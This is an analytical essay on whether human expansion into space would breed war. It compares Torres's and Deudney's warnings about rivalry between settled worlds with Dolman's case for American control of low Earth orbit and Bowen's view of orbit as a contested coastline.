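# Does expansion into space breed war? Everett Dolman, Bleddyn Bowen and the interplanetary security dilemma

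## The claim that settling space would lead to war

Advocates of settling Mars, the asteroids or artificial habitats commonly argue that a species living on several worlds can outlast a disaster on one of them. Some scholars argue that settlement would instead endanger the species, by creating new enemies with more powerful weapons and nobody able to keep the peace between them. The work of four authors is most relevant to whether these scholars are right. Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that a settled universe would be a place of permanent mutual fear. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into the solar system endangers both human survival and human freedom. Everett Dolman, an American theorist of strategy, argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that American control of low Earth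 orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, would prevent war there. Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of international relations in Britain, treats Earth orbit in *War in Space* (2020) as a contested extension of politics on the ground. Dolman and Bowen write mainly about states that share one planet, so applying their theories to a war between Earth and Mars requires inference.

### Anarchy, realism and the security dilemma

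In international relations, *anarchy* is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them. Norway and Sweden live under anarchy in this sense, though nobody expects them to fight. A government under attack has no police to call, so it must rely on its own forces and whatever allies choose to come. *Realism* is the school that explains state behaviour by competition for power and security under these conditions. Realists need not think that governments are greedy or cruel. Even a government that only wants to survive has a reason to arm, because it cannot know what its neighbours will want in twenty years.

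This easily leads to the *security dilemma*, in which one party's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody wants war. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus, illustrates it with two neighbours. You are not sure that your neighbour means you no harm, so you start to carry a knife. She cannot tell whether you plan to defend yourself or attack her, so she buys a gun. You have both only taken precautions, but you are both in more danger than before. Promises help little, since a neighbour who did plan murder would make the same ones. A police force would help, because you could then both leave your weapons at home without having to rely on each other's good faith.

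A security dilemma escalates slowly when each side can see what the other is building, when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and when striking first brings no great advantage. Much of the dispute about space is over whether those conditions would hold there.

They need not hold equally in the two settings that the debate often merges. One is Earth orbit, where states that share a planet already compete over machines. George Perkovich (2022), in *An Inflection Point for Space*, recalls that China accused SpaceX of flying two satellites too close to the Chinese space station in July and October 2021. A month after the second approach, Russia tested a weapon on one of its own disused satellites, leaving at least 1,500 pieces of debris in low Earth orbit. This rivalry matters on the ground because armies and economies depend on satellites. A Pentagon official told Perkovich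 that nuclear war was most likely to start with American and Chinese attacks on each other's space assets during a conventional war.

War between settled worlds would be different, because its parties would be whole societies living permanently on different bodies under their own governments. No such society exists, so any claim about how they would behave is a forecast or an analogy with Earth's past. Distance also matters because it delays communication. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, years or decades to reach the nearer stars, and millions of years to reach other galaxies. A government that could manage the shortest of those delays might be unable to manage the longest. Torres draws most examples from the stars, while Deudney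 draws his from the solar system.

### Torres's argument

Torres set out the full argument in a 2018 paper for the journal *Futures*, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had reasoned that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of worthwhile lives. The Nautilus essay cites an estimate by Ćirković of 10<sup>46</sup> people per century if humans settled the local supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to derive a rule called "maxipok", which is to make an acceptable outcome as probable as possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a step-by-step reconstruction of the paper, explains that Torres prefers a "maximin" rule, which is to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. Torres thinks the worst outcome of settlement is a war that ends everything or fills the universe with suffering.

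The path to war would begin with biological divergence. Populations would evolve apart, as animals do on islands, because each planet or rotating habitat would select for different traits. Torres expects deliberate modification of bodies and brains to matter far more than natural selection. It could produce beings with unfamiliar emotions, mental abilities and lifespans. Cultures, languages, religions and forms of government would also diverge. Eventually, some populations might be unable to communicate with each other, and might even doubt that the others were conscious. A species that thought another was no more conscious than a stone would feel no duty to spare it.

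Torres argues that divergence on that scale destroys trust and creates a security dilemma. Governments on Earth can at least guess what frightens each other, because they are all made up of humans. Species that cannot read each other's motives would see every precaution as a possible preparation for attack. Torres stresses that the resulting spiral of suspicion can raise the risk of war even when every party has peaceful intentions.

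The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals escaped the same trap by submitting to a "Leviathan", a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. He meant this as a justification of the state rather than as history, though the psychologist Steven Pinker credits the Leviathan with much of the decline of violence in recent centuries. Torres thinks settled worlds could not create one for themselves, because law enforcement is worthless if it arrives too late, as it would be if police took three weeks to answer a call about a robbery. One of the essay's examples is the planet Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light years away. A call for help from there would take twenty years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about eighty more to respond. Help would therefore arrive a century after the crime, even though the planet is close to Earth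 by the standards of the galaxy.

States on Earth have no Leviathan above them either, yet they are not always at war, so Torres has to show that what keeps the peace among them would fail in space. Some political scientists hold that democracies rarely fight one another, and others hold that trading partners rarely do. Torres answers that settlements may not be democracies and may have nothing to trade.

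That leaves deterrence, the threat to destroy anyone who attacks first, which the United States and the Soviet Union practised during the Cold War. Deterrence works only if the victim can tell who struck, can still strike back, and can make potential attackers believe both. Torres doubts that any of these conditions would hold. The victim might never identify the attacker among the vast number of armed populations in its part of the galaxy. Defences have also tended to lag behind new weapons, and even a short lag is long enough for a sufficiently powerful weapon to annihilate a civilisation. Once deterrence fails, even a peaceful civilisation has a reason to attack if it worries that its neighbour might attack some day and concludes that it is safest to remove the danger now.

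Torres lists some weapons that engineers can already describe, such as redirected asteroids, lasers and "sun guns" that concentrate sunlight on a target. The list also includes a particle accelerator that tips the universe into a more stable energy state, creating a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. The *Futures* paper also mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, which Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, calls bad science fiction. Torres argues that the extreme weapons make a large number of settled populations dangerous in itself, because it would take only one to use them. That population might be a suicidal cult, or a colony that holds an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, and decides to end suffering by ending life. If, to use invented figures, three billion populations existed and each independently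 had a one-in-a-billion chance of using such a weapon, the chance that none would use it would be about 5 per cent.

Torres concludes that humanity should delay settling space for as long as it can, and calls every second of delay "immensely desirable". Philosophical Disquisitions cautiously reads the argument as claiming that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, but notes that Torres sometimes seems to want a stronger claim. Torres does go further in a passage that Ćirković quotes in his reply, which describes perpetual anxiety, broken by actual fighting, as among "the most probable results" of settlement. Under a maximin rule, the bare possibility of the worst outcome is enough to condemn settlement. A reader who instead weighs outcomes by their likelihood needs the stronger claim to justify delay.

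Torres's argument rests partly on ideas from international relations and political philosophy: that parties without a common ruler must defend themselves, that their defences can provoke others, that a ruler can end the resulting spiral, and that deterrence depends on identifying the attacker and surviving the attack. Scholars developed these ideas by studying human beings on one planet. The rest of the argument consists of forecasts and assumptions. Torres predicts that settlers will diverge into species that cannot understand each other, that they will number in the billions, and that attack will have the advantage over defence. Torres also assumes that no other technological species exists. The speed of light is a physical limit, but the conclusion that no government could work across the resulting delays is a prediction about institutions. The claim that space would be worse than Earth,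 where states have always lived with anarchy, depends on these forecasts.

### Deudney's argument

Torres says that Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, then forthcoming, inspired the *Futures* paper, so the two works are not independent support for the claim. Deudney has written about the politics of space since the early 1980s. His field is geopolitics, the study of how geography and technology together shape politics. According to The Space Review, he develops twelve geopolitical propositions in the book, applies them to the future, and concludes that space settlement belongs in the same category as nuclear war.

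His target is what he calls *space expansionism*. The term covers programmes to enlarge human activity in space, whether for settlement, military advantage or the protection of Earth, and the long tradition of advocacy behind them. In an interview that Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* reproduces, Deudney dates that tradition back a little over a century. Ian Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, lays out the three strands that Deudney separates:

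- Military space expansionism seeks strategic advantage. Deudney associates it with Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States, and who proposed nuclear-armed platforms in orbit.
- Habitat space expansionism seeks to settle other worlds, mine them and build very large structures in space. Its patron is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.
- Planetary security space expansionism uses space to protect Earth, for instance by watching over the environment and over arms agreements. Deudney links it to the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

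Deudney supports the planetary security programme and opposes the other two. A 2020 essay in Boston Review describes only two camps and puts von Braun and Tsiolkovsky in the same one. That grouping highlights Deudney's suspicion that the dream of settling space has never fully separated from the military work that made rockets possible.

The case against military expansion starts with a weapon that already exists, the ballistic missile. In Deudney (2016), *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, an interview about the coming book, he describes the missiles that carry nuclear warheads as the largest space programme to date, although few people recognise them as one. They spend much of their flight above the atmosphere and can reach another continent in under half an hour. Deudney objects mainly to this speed. In *Whole Earth Security* (1983), he had argued that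 nuclear explosives carried by missiles this fast would leave humans no time to take part in the crucial decisions, and would tempt governments to build automatic systems to decide instead. In his view, the use of space has already made catastrophic nuclear war more likely, and the most successful space programme has been the arms control that limited the missiles. Bowen, in a review of the book, disputes that missiles are space weapons in any practical sense. Cody Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, suspects that Deudney makes the claim to show that the record so far is bad, so that people who promise that the next step will be safe have more to prove.

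Asteroid deflection is the clearest case of a protective technology that doubles as a weapon, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. In his reply to Torres, Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the natural risk as about a one in a hundred million chance each year of an impact that would end humanity. With a natural risk that small, even a slight yearly chance of deliberate misuse would leave Earth worse off with the technology than without it. Crawford, a planetary scientist who wants humans to expand into space, still suspects that Deudney is right on this point as long as anarchy between worlds persists.

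Deudney argues that a space settlement that had become Earth's rival could aim an asteroid at it. He expects the solar system to resemble human life before the last five centuries of globalisation, when societies lived almost as separate islands. Earth would be badly placed in this "solar archipelago" because it lies at the bottom of a deep gravity well. According to the Boston Review essay, a rocket must reach about 25,000 miles per hour to escape Earth, while an attacker on the Moon, an asteroid or Mars starts from much higher ground. Deudney also expects settlers to diverge biologically, faster with genetic engineering, until several intelligent species live around the Sun. Kenneth Roy (2020), in a review of *Dark Skies*, adds that a general agreement not to modify humans would be of little use, because a single isolated settlement could ignore it. Deudney, who describes the settlement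 project as "an expensive suicide cult", counts the replacement of humans by such successors as a form of extinction.

Deudney argues that anarchy has gone together with rivalry and violence throughout history, so anyone who expects anarchy between worlds to be harmless must explain why. This creates a presumption that the islands would fight but doesn't prove it. He adds that the civil technology of a spacefaring society would have far more destructive potential than nuclear weapons. He considers a federation of worlds as a solution but rejects it as impractical. Crawford reports that he bases this on the failure of attempts to federate the British Empire. Deudney therefore worries less about a small base on Mars than about what it would grow into, and he compares the first Martian colony to the first cancer cell in a body.

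Deudney argues that the threat to liberty would start inside the settlements, which many enthusiasts imagine as refuges for free people. He compares them to ships, which are "never governed as democraties", in a line quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023). On Mars or in an orbiting habitat, a few people would control everyone's air, water and light. One saboteur could kill the whole community, which gives its leaders a reason to watch everybody, and a citizen who disliked the regime could not simply leave.

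Deudney also thinks freedom on Earth would suffer, because expansion could produce a harsh world government in several ways. Orbit is the high ground, and a state that filled it with weapons able to fire on the ground would in effect rule the world. Very large orbital structures, such as those some advocates propose to relieve energy shortages, would also have a military use, and Deudney thinks it unrealistic to expect their owners not to exploit it. Settlement would lead to the same result through fear. With armed rivals on other worlds, the people of Earth would have to unite for defence and surround their planet with weapons, and people who live under permanent threat tolerate a great deal from their government.

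Deudney instead proposes a programme centred on Earth, which Perkovich describes in the most detail. States would dismantle every ballistic missile built to deliver nuclear weapons, and would agree not to develop or deploy orbiting weapons that attack objects in orbit. They would strengthen the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, use satellites to monitor natural and man-made threats, and explore the solar system together to gain knowledge. The major space powers would run asteroid defence as a joint venture, with verification that none of them was building a deflection system alone. States would give up some projects, including large structures in orbit and colonies on Mars or the asteroids. Deudney accepts, however, that humanity must leave Earth in the very long term, and Crawford reports that Deudney has in mind a wait of at least several centuries.

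### No ruler, or a single ruler

Torres and Deudney agree that settlers would diverge, that they would have terrible weapons, and that nobody should hurry to settle space. They disagree about the solution. Torres's central premise is that space would have no ruler, so a government that could police the galaxy would remove most of the danger. Deudney thinks such a government could itself be a catastrophe. He has long looked for an arrangement between anarchy and a single government, modeled on arms control, in which states restrain one another, slow their weapons down and dismantle them without anyone ruling over them.

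This is also why he thinks it so important to keep humanity in one place. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to mobilise for war, so its citizens could safely keep it weak and divided. Settling space would create such enemies, and people on Earth would then face both anarchy among the worlds and hierarchy at home as their defence against it.

Torres and Deudney also use different geographic arguments. Torres relies on delays of decades or more to show that no government could keep order. That reasoning gives Deudney little support, because he considers settlement beyond the solar system infeasible on any timescale worth planning for, and his rival worlds could exchange messages within hours. He bases his case instead on divergence, Earth's exposed position and the poor record of federation across long distances. He also fears that a single state could try to dominate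 the planet from Earth orbit. That would require no settlers, and the technology is far closer to being available than the technology for a Martian city. Dolman had recommended in 2002 that the United States take control of Earth orbit as a way to keep the peace.

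## Dolman's case for American control of near-Earth space

In *Astropolitik*, Dolman sorts earlier geopolitical thought into categories that Deudney drew up, and credits him throughout, but their recommendations are nearly opposite. Dolman thinks some state will probably take the commanding position in orbit that Deudney fears, so he wants it to be the United States. He distinguishes *astropolitics*, the study of how the terrain of space shapes strategy, from *Astropolitik*, the strategy of using that terrain to make one state dominant over the whole Earth.

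### Lessons from the sea and the railway

Dolman borrowed the idea of a chokepoint from Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who published his main work in 1890. Mahan argued that a navy could command the sea without patrolling all of it. Ships can sail in any direction, but trade keeps to the cheapest routes, which pass through a few narrow places such as Gibraltar, the Suez Canal and the Strait of Malacca. A fairly small force at these places could control the world's traffic, since going around them would take more time and fuel. Mahan also wanted American bases at intervals across the ocean, in Hawaii for example, where ships could take on coal.

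The British geographer Halford Mackinder thought railways would end the advantage of sea power. They would let one state organise the resources of the Eurasian interior, which he called the heartland, and eventually rule the world from it. He saw Eastern Europe as the way into the heartland, so he thought Britain had to keep any single power from holding it. Dolman takes from this the general rule that a state should control the vital position if it can, and otherwise deny it to its rivals.

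Dolman applies the scheme to four regions. Terra, which is Earth's surface and atmosphere, serves as the coast. Earth space runs from the lowest usable orbit to just beyond geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Lunar space extends to just beyond the Moon's orbit, and solar space is the rest of the solar system. Solar space, with its metals and energy, is the new heartland, and Earth space is the new eastern Europe. Dolman models his own summary on Mackinder's three-sentence chain, beginning "Who controls low-Earth orbit controls near-Earth space." He goes on to say that whoever controls near-Earth space dominates Earth, and whoever dominates Earth decides the future of humanity.

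### Gravity as terrain

The difficulty of a journey in space depends more on delta-v, the total change of speed that the engines must supply, than on distance, because a spacecraft in a stable orbit coasts without burning fuel. Much of the delta-v goes into climbing out of gravity wells, the regions around massive bodies where gravity pulls a craft back. According to figures that Dolman quotes, the trip from low Earth orbit to lunar orbit takes about five days and 4,100 metres per second of delta-v. That is less than half the delta-v needed to get from the ground into low orbit, a climb of only a hundred kilometres or so. Flying from the Moon to Mars takes less delta-v than flying from Earth to the Moon.

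The usual fuel-saving path between two circular orbits is the Hohmann transfer. The engines fire once to stretch the lower orbit into an ellipse that just touches the higher orbit. The craft coasts to the far end of the ellipse, where the engines fire again to make the path circular.

Suppose a satellite is 300 km above the equator and its owner wants it in geostationary orbit. Measured from Earth's centre, the two orbits have radii of 6,678 km and 42,164 km. The satellite's speed at any point is

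v = √(μ(2/r − 1/a))

where r is its distance from Earth's centre, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and μ is a constant for Earth's gravity, about 398,600 km³/s². For the transfer ellipse, a is the average of the two radii, 24,421 km.

| Stage | Speed before | Speed after | Delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burn, at 300 km | 7.73 km/s | 10.15 km/s | 2.43 km/s |
| Coast of about 5¼ hours | 10.15 km/s | 1.61 km/s | none |
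| Second burn, at geostationary height | 1.61 km/s | 3.07 km/s | 1.47 km/s |

The total is about 3.9 km/s. Dolman's figures imply 3.8 km/s, and a slightly higher starting orbit would account for the difference. A satellite launched from Florida would need more, because its engines must also remove the tilt of its first orbit.

Dolman expects commercial and military traffic to settle into Hohmann transfers, as merchant ships settled into sea lanes, because faster routes burn much more fuel. He looks for chokepoints along the transfers. The first is low Earth orbit, which everything leaving Earth must pass through. The second is the geostationary belt, where room is limited because neighbouring satellites can interfere with each other's signals. He also suggests bases farther out at the Lagrange points, five places where a craft can keep a fixed position relative to Earth and the Moon, though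 he considers only two of them stable enough to be useful.

Dolman's physics is sound, but it doesn't create a chokepoint like Gibraltar. A satellite can begin its transfer from any point on its low orbit, which shifts the rest of its path, so there is no fixed place from which to guard the route. Low Earth orbit is narrow in height but surrounds the planet, so a state that wanted to close it would need enough weapons to cover all of it.

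Dolman's treatment of low Earth orbit as high ground also has a problem. He follows G. Harry Stine, who argued in 1981 that weapons higher in a gravity well have two advantages: they gain energy as they fall toward a target, and their operators have more time to see an attack coming. Dolman places low Earth orbit "near the top of the Earth's gravity well", but lifting an object 300 km takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed to lift it out of the well. Even including the energy of orbital speed, putting a satellite there takes only about half the energy needed to escape. On Stine's reasoning, a rival in geostationary orbit would have the better position. Low orbit is close to rockets as they climb, however, so Dolman's plan makes more sense as a way to control access to space.

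### Leaving the treaty and seizing low orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Deudney wants to strengthen, forbids states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space or putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Dolman sees the treaty as a Cold War manoeuvre, though its admirers consider it a triumph of cooperation. He argues that neither superpower could be sure what the other would soon be able to do, so each preferred to keep space unowned rather than risk its enemy owning it.

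Dolman argues that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty slowed exploration beyond low orbit, because states with no prospect of acquiring territory on the Moon or Mars had little reason to pay for going there. His main evidence is that the slowdown followed the treaty, though he recognises the danger of inferring a cause from timing alone. His own history suggests another cause. If states funded the race to the Moon because of their rivalry, as he insists, one would expect funding to fall sharply once somebody had won.

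Dolman's plan has three steps. The United States would first withdraw from the treaty regime and announce a new one based on property and free markets. States might divide the Moon into several thousand tracts and the geostationary belt into 360 slots, then share them out by lot or some other fair method. A country without rockets could rent its share to one that had them.

The United States would also take military control of low Earth orbit at once, using lasers or projectiles that destroy targets by impact. These weapons would keep other states from stationing military equipment there and would destroy anti-satellite weapons on the ground. Foreigners could still trade and explore if they gave advance notice of each craft's mission and flight plan. Dolman says this would amount to "a police blockade of all current spaceports".

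Finally, Dolman proposes a national agency to coordinate civil, commercial and military projects and cut duplication. It would also run what he calls propaganda. Crewed flights would increase because they win public support.

### Peace through dominance

Dolman argues that American control of near-Earth space would prevent war. He assumes that weapons are coming to space whatever the United States does. Those who want space to remain a sanctuary point out that states depend on satellites to watch a crisis, so an attack on them could look like the start of a war. Dolman replies that the spacefaring states praised the sanctuary in public while they quietly prepared weapons. If some state is going to arm first, he would prefer it to be a liberal democracy with enough of a lead to keep everyone else out.

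Dolman argues that no rival would then bother to compete, because any challenger would have to launch its weapons through a region the Americans already held and could lose them before they were ready for use. Using a little force early would therefore prevent a larger war. In effect, he hopes to end the security dilemma by convincing rivals that they have no chance of success.

Dolman expects other states to come to accept American control and eventually regard it as a public good, especially if the American system also defended them. The system would include interceptors in orbit that could destroy a ballistic missile shortly after launch, whoever had fired it. If India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other, for example, the United States could shoot down missiles from both sides without sending troops or choosing an ally.

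A rival might attack before the system is complete. Critics raised this problem when President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, warning that the Soviet Union might strike while its missiles could still get through. Dolman finds the idea astonishing because it assumes that a protected America would destroy the Soviet Union, though it had not done so when it alone had nuclear weapons. This is a fair answer to the fear of annihilation, but a weaker one to the fear of being bullied. A government with that fear could attack the unfinished satellites instead of American cities.

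One of Dolman's own examples helps to test whether rivals would accept a benign hegemon. Britain has an economy of 100 units and Prussia one of 40, and under free trade both grow by 10 per cent over five years, to 110 and 44. Prussia is richer and its output is still 40 per cent of Britain's, but the gap has widened from 60 units to 66. Prussia would have had to grow by 25 per cent to keep the gap at 60.

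Dolman uses the example to argue that the largest economy gains most from an open system and should gladly pay to police it. He also says that, for a realist, relative gains matter more than absolute ones. On that view Prussia has a reason to resist, because the state that controls the trade routes would pull further ahead and Prussia would have to trust it not to abuse its lead. A government interested only in prosperity might accept the bargain, but Dolman's theory assumes that governments also care about power. His choice of Prussia also weakens the argument, because Prussia went on to unite Germany, which built a battle fleet to challenge Britain before 1914. Dolman himself notes that Mahan's books influenced German policy.

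### Dolman's reservations

Dolman has reservations about his own plan. He gave *Astropolitik* its German ending as a warning, to recall Geopolitik, the school of thought the Nazis used to justify conquest. He calls the strategy "neither necessary nor inevitable" and says it is not desirable. He thinks a lasting policy of this kind would do harm, and that a united humanity would explore space more efficiently. He concedes that people who believe the world is dangerous tend to act in ways that make it so. He also accepts as valid the objection that his plan would spread a system of states with an "abysmal war record" into space.

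Dolman reconciles these beliefs with his recommendation to seize low orbit by treating American dominance as a temporary stage. He expects American control to make investment safe, the wealth of space to help democracy spread, and national rivalry to fade as people come to think of themselves as citizens of Earth. This reasoning is consistent but incomplete, because he does not explain how the United States would hand over control or why it would want to.

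The reservations also weaken the case for urgency. Dolman says in his introduction that he does not regard a harsh, competitive future in space as inevitable or even probable, but he later justifies immediate action by saying that space weapons are inevitable. He could reply that states may arm without living in constant hostility, but then waiting is less dangerous than he assumes.

Dolman also does not expect the unity he hopes for to include everyone. He predicts that radiation and weightlessness will change the bodies of people who live in space, and that distance will weaken Earth's authority over them. The people of every self-sustaining moon, asteroid or large station would come to govern themselves and resent attempts to control them. He compares the result to the city-states of ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy, and suggests that Thucydides and Machiavelli may be better guides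 to it than Kant. His view here is close to that of Torres and Deudney, although his three steps include nothing to prevent this outcome.

### The charge of empire

The political scientists Jonathan Havercroft and Raymond Duvall argue that this kind of hegemony would amount to empire. Burris (2013), a US Air Force lawyer, draws on their reasoning in *Astroimpolitic*. Great powers protect their independence partly through deterrence, and an effective American missile defence would take that away from every other power. Those powers would keep their territory but lose much of their ability to refuse American demands, and the United States would become "a sovereign of the globe". Havercroft and Duvall add that whenever imperial powers have improved their weapons, their opponents have found new ways to resist.

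This objection is strongest if the defence works nearly perfectly. A defence that let some missiles through would leave other nuclear powers able to retaliate, but it would fail to provide the protection that Dolman offers the world in exchange for obedience.

In *New Frontiers, Old Realities*, Dolman (2012) offers a partial answer. Space weapons are expensive, and he would pay for them by cutting aircraft carriers, fighters and, above all, troops stationed abroad. The United States could then punish other states from orbit but would be less able to occupy them. He asks which a hostile government would find more threatening, a dozen lasers overhead or a dozen infantry divisions on its border.

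Burris objects that this defines sovereignty too narrowly. A state that must obey or be bombarded has lost control of its affairs even without foreign soldiers on its soil, and a missile from orbit violates its territory as much as one from a ship. Dolman may well be right that governments fear occupation more, but American dominance could be less frightening than invasion and still be far from acceptable.

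### The predicted war with China

Dolman opens his 2012 article by predicting that a coming war with China will be over control of space, and adds that it may already have begun. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, and Dolman thought the same method could threaten every American satellite in low orbit. He borrows his general theory from Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and Sparta's fear of it. He admits that trade and diplomacy were drawing the United States and China together in almost every other area, but he considers space an exception because Americans try to build trust through openness while Chinese strategists see safety in concealment.

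Dolman's solution is still for the United States to seize low Earth orbit first. He argues that rivals would not follow, because catching up would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the Americans could block early attempts. Yet if China moved first, he says, the United States would have to enter a "perhaps ruinous" arms race or accept a lesser place in the world. So he expects China to give up in a position where he expects the United States to keep competing. He defends the difference by saying that American control would preserve an order that most states tolerate, whereas China would be trying to overturn it. That might reassure a small trading state, but it gives China, the state he is trying to deter, little reason to feel safe.

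Dolman concedes that the political will was missing and calls his vision "not currently viable". Burris thinks the vision is dangerous even as an idea, because Chinese officers read American strategists and may take such predictions as a sign of what Washington intends. He first objects that Dolman never says what either side would be trying to gain from the war. The article also leaves out nuclear deterrence, although no two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a full-scale war. Burris suspects that Dolman cast China as the enemy to justify a plan he already had, since he proposed seizing low orbit ten years before he warned about China.

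He also doubts that the course of history is fixed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by one account, President Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if an adviser had not told him that he had seven days to decide instead of two. No theory of rising powers could have predicted that advice. This is evidence against the claim that war is inevitable, but not against the weaker claim that a rising China makes war more likely, which would be enough to justify some preparation.

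Burris is most persuasive about the years when the weapons are still being built. Other governments would see the United States testing weapons that it described as unstoppable, and he asks why they would wait for it to finish. They might claim a right to act in self-defence after the Americans had cut their conventional forces to pay for the project, and Dolman's plan could then cause the war he wants to avoid.

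Leaving the Outer Space Treaty would not remove the legal obstacle either. Burris argues that decades of practice have turned its main principles into customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the treaty. Placing conventional weapons in orbit would generally be lawful, but denying other states access to space would not. A realist may answer that no court could make the United States comply, but Dolman's new property regime depends on other states recognising the tracts and slots it allocates, and Burris sees no reason for them to consent.

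An orbital force would also be a tempting target. Burris warns that if the United States gave up much of its army, navy and air force to pay for it, a rival that found a way to disable the satellites could undo American power in a single attack. The rival would not need its own orbital fleet. China launched its 2007 weapon from the ground, and Bowen compares orbit to a coastline because it is so close to the ground.

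## Bowen's case that Earth orbit is a coastline

Bowen agrees with Dolman that states at war will probably attack each other's satellites, but he doubts that any state could rule Earth from orbit. He first developed his theory in *Spacepower and Space Warfare* (2015), the doctoral thesis that he later revised into *War in Space*. The theory has seven propositions, which he explains in *7 Principles of Space Warfare* (2022), an edited extract from the book. In plain words, they are:

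1. States fight in space for the command of space, which means securing their own use of it and limiting an enemy's.
2. Spacepower, the ability to use space for political ends, rests mostly on infrastructure, which is tied to the ground.
3. A state that commands space does not thereby command Earth.
4. States command space by using or blocking the routes along which spacecraft and signals travel, and some routes and positions matter more than others.
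5. Earth orbit is like a coastline, where states can manoeuvre to support a war whose main fighting is elsewhere.
6. People value space for what it does on Earth, so space forces tend to lose arguments over money to older services.
7. Satellites are spread out, and they force armies to spread out too, because they help weapons hit anything that gathers in one place.

### Commanding space without commanding Earth

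Bowen (2017), in *From the sea... to outer space*, divides the command of space into control and denial. A state has control when it can use its own satellites without serious disruption, and it practises denial when it stops an enemy from using theirs. Denial requires hardly any presence in space. North Korea, for example, could disable American satellites by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude, although it would gain no use of space. A state doesn't need complete control, only enough in the right orbits, and for long enough, to do what it wants on the ground.

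A dominant position brings little advantage if nobody exploits it. In Bowen's example, the French navy beat the English and their allies at the battle of Beachy Head in 1690, but France then made no serious attempt to cut the sea route between England and Ireland, where William III was winning the war on land.

He finds the same limits in recent wars. In 1991 satellite navigation guided an American army corps across the Iraqi desert, but the coalition struggled to find Iraq's Scud missiles because the Iraqis had learned to hide the signs that satellites and aircraft could detect. In 2003 American aircraft used satellite data to hit Iraq's Republican Guard during a sandstorm, but in the same campaign Iraqi forces seriously damaged 31 of the 32 Apache helicopters sent against one division and captured the other. The United States had almost undisputed use of space in Iraq and Afghanistan after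 2001, yet it failed to leave Iraq at peace or finish off the Taliban. Satellite images also showed Russia's military build-up before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as Phillip Pattee, a retired US Navy commander, recalls in a review of *Original Sin* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, but the warning did not prevent the invasion.

Bowen calls the belief that events in space determine events on Earth "astrodeterminism", and he quotes Dolman's claim about low Earth orbit and the destiny of humankind as an example. He thinks Dolman is describing a distant future in which humans harvest essential resources beyond Earth. As long as people live on land and get their resources from Earth, Bowen expects spacepower to have trouble deciding wars by itself.

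Dolman could answer that none of these wars tested his plan, because the American satellites were unarmed. The search for the Scuds is still a problem for him, because his orbital force would have to find and destroy anti-satellite weapons on the ground, and some of those would also be mobile and hidden.

### Infrastructure that depends on the ground

About 2,500 satellites were in orbit when Bowen spoke to the Wavell Room (2020), a British defence website. Nearly all provided services such as communications, navigation and images, and hardly any carried weapons. These services also require launch sites, control stations, receivers and trained people, so an enemy can attack them without touching a satellite. Bowen counts an air raid on a ground station as part of the struggle for the command of space. An enemy could also jam signals, break into control software or assassinate a small country's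 few experts.

Two incidents show how much can depend on GPS. In March 1997 an input error disturbed one satellite's timing signal for six seconds, and 110 of 800 mobile phone sites in the eastern United States went down for a few hours. During the 1991 Gulf War the network was still incomplete, and a British commander recalled that his troops got lost for about fifteen minutes every morning and evening, when the satellites were out of range. Iraq never took advantage of these gaps, possibly because it did not know about them.

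But infrastructure of this kind is hard to destroy completely. The designers of GPS planned for 21 working satellites, and up to three could fail before the service became seriously worse. Bowen therefore doubts that a major space power has a single point of failure that an enemy could attack.

### Why a coastline and not an ocean

Most earlier theories of spacepower are what Bowen calls "bluewater" theories, which model space on the open ocean as island powers such as Britain used it. Britain had to cross the sea to reach almost any enemy or colony, so its strategists thought about great fleets, distant possessions and the protection of trade. Dolman's use of Mahan belongs to this tradition. Bowen considers Mahan more cautious about decisive battles than his reputation suggests and doesn't reject him. But he thinks the open ocean is the wrong model for Earth orbit, because states that fight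 over satellites are on the same planet and can usually reach each other by land, sea or air.

He therefore turns to continental powers such as France, Russia, India and China, for which the sea was usually a flank of a land war. He relies mainly on Raoul Castex, a French admiral who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century. Castex's central idea is strategic manoeuvre, which means moving forces to wherever they will most improve the overall position, often in a secondary theatre. Raids on merchant ships rarely win a war, but they may draw the enemy's fleet away from the place that matters. By analogy, an attack on communications satellites could force an army to change its plans at a critical moment.

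John Klein, another theorist of space warfare, argued that a state with command of space could use space as a barrier and decide how much of a war to fight. Bowen replies that this depends on geography, since India could cut Pakistan off from space entirely and still face Pakistani forces across their shared border.

Forces on a coast can also attack ships. In the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95, Japanese troops captured part of the fortress of Wei-hai-wei from the land side and turned some of its guns on the Chinese fleet. Missiles, lasers and jammers on the ground can threaten satellites in much the same way. A ground weapon covers a cone of space that widens with height, and a satellite is at risk whenever it passes through. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth about every 90 minutes and passes over many countries, so the United States may have to defend satellites within range of a launcher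 in China.

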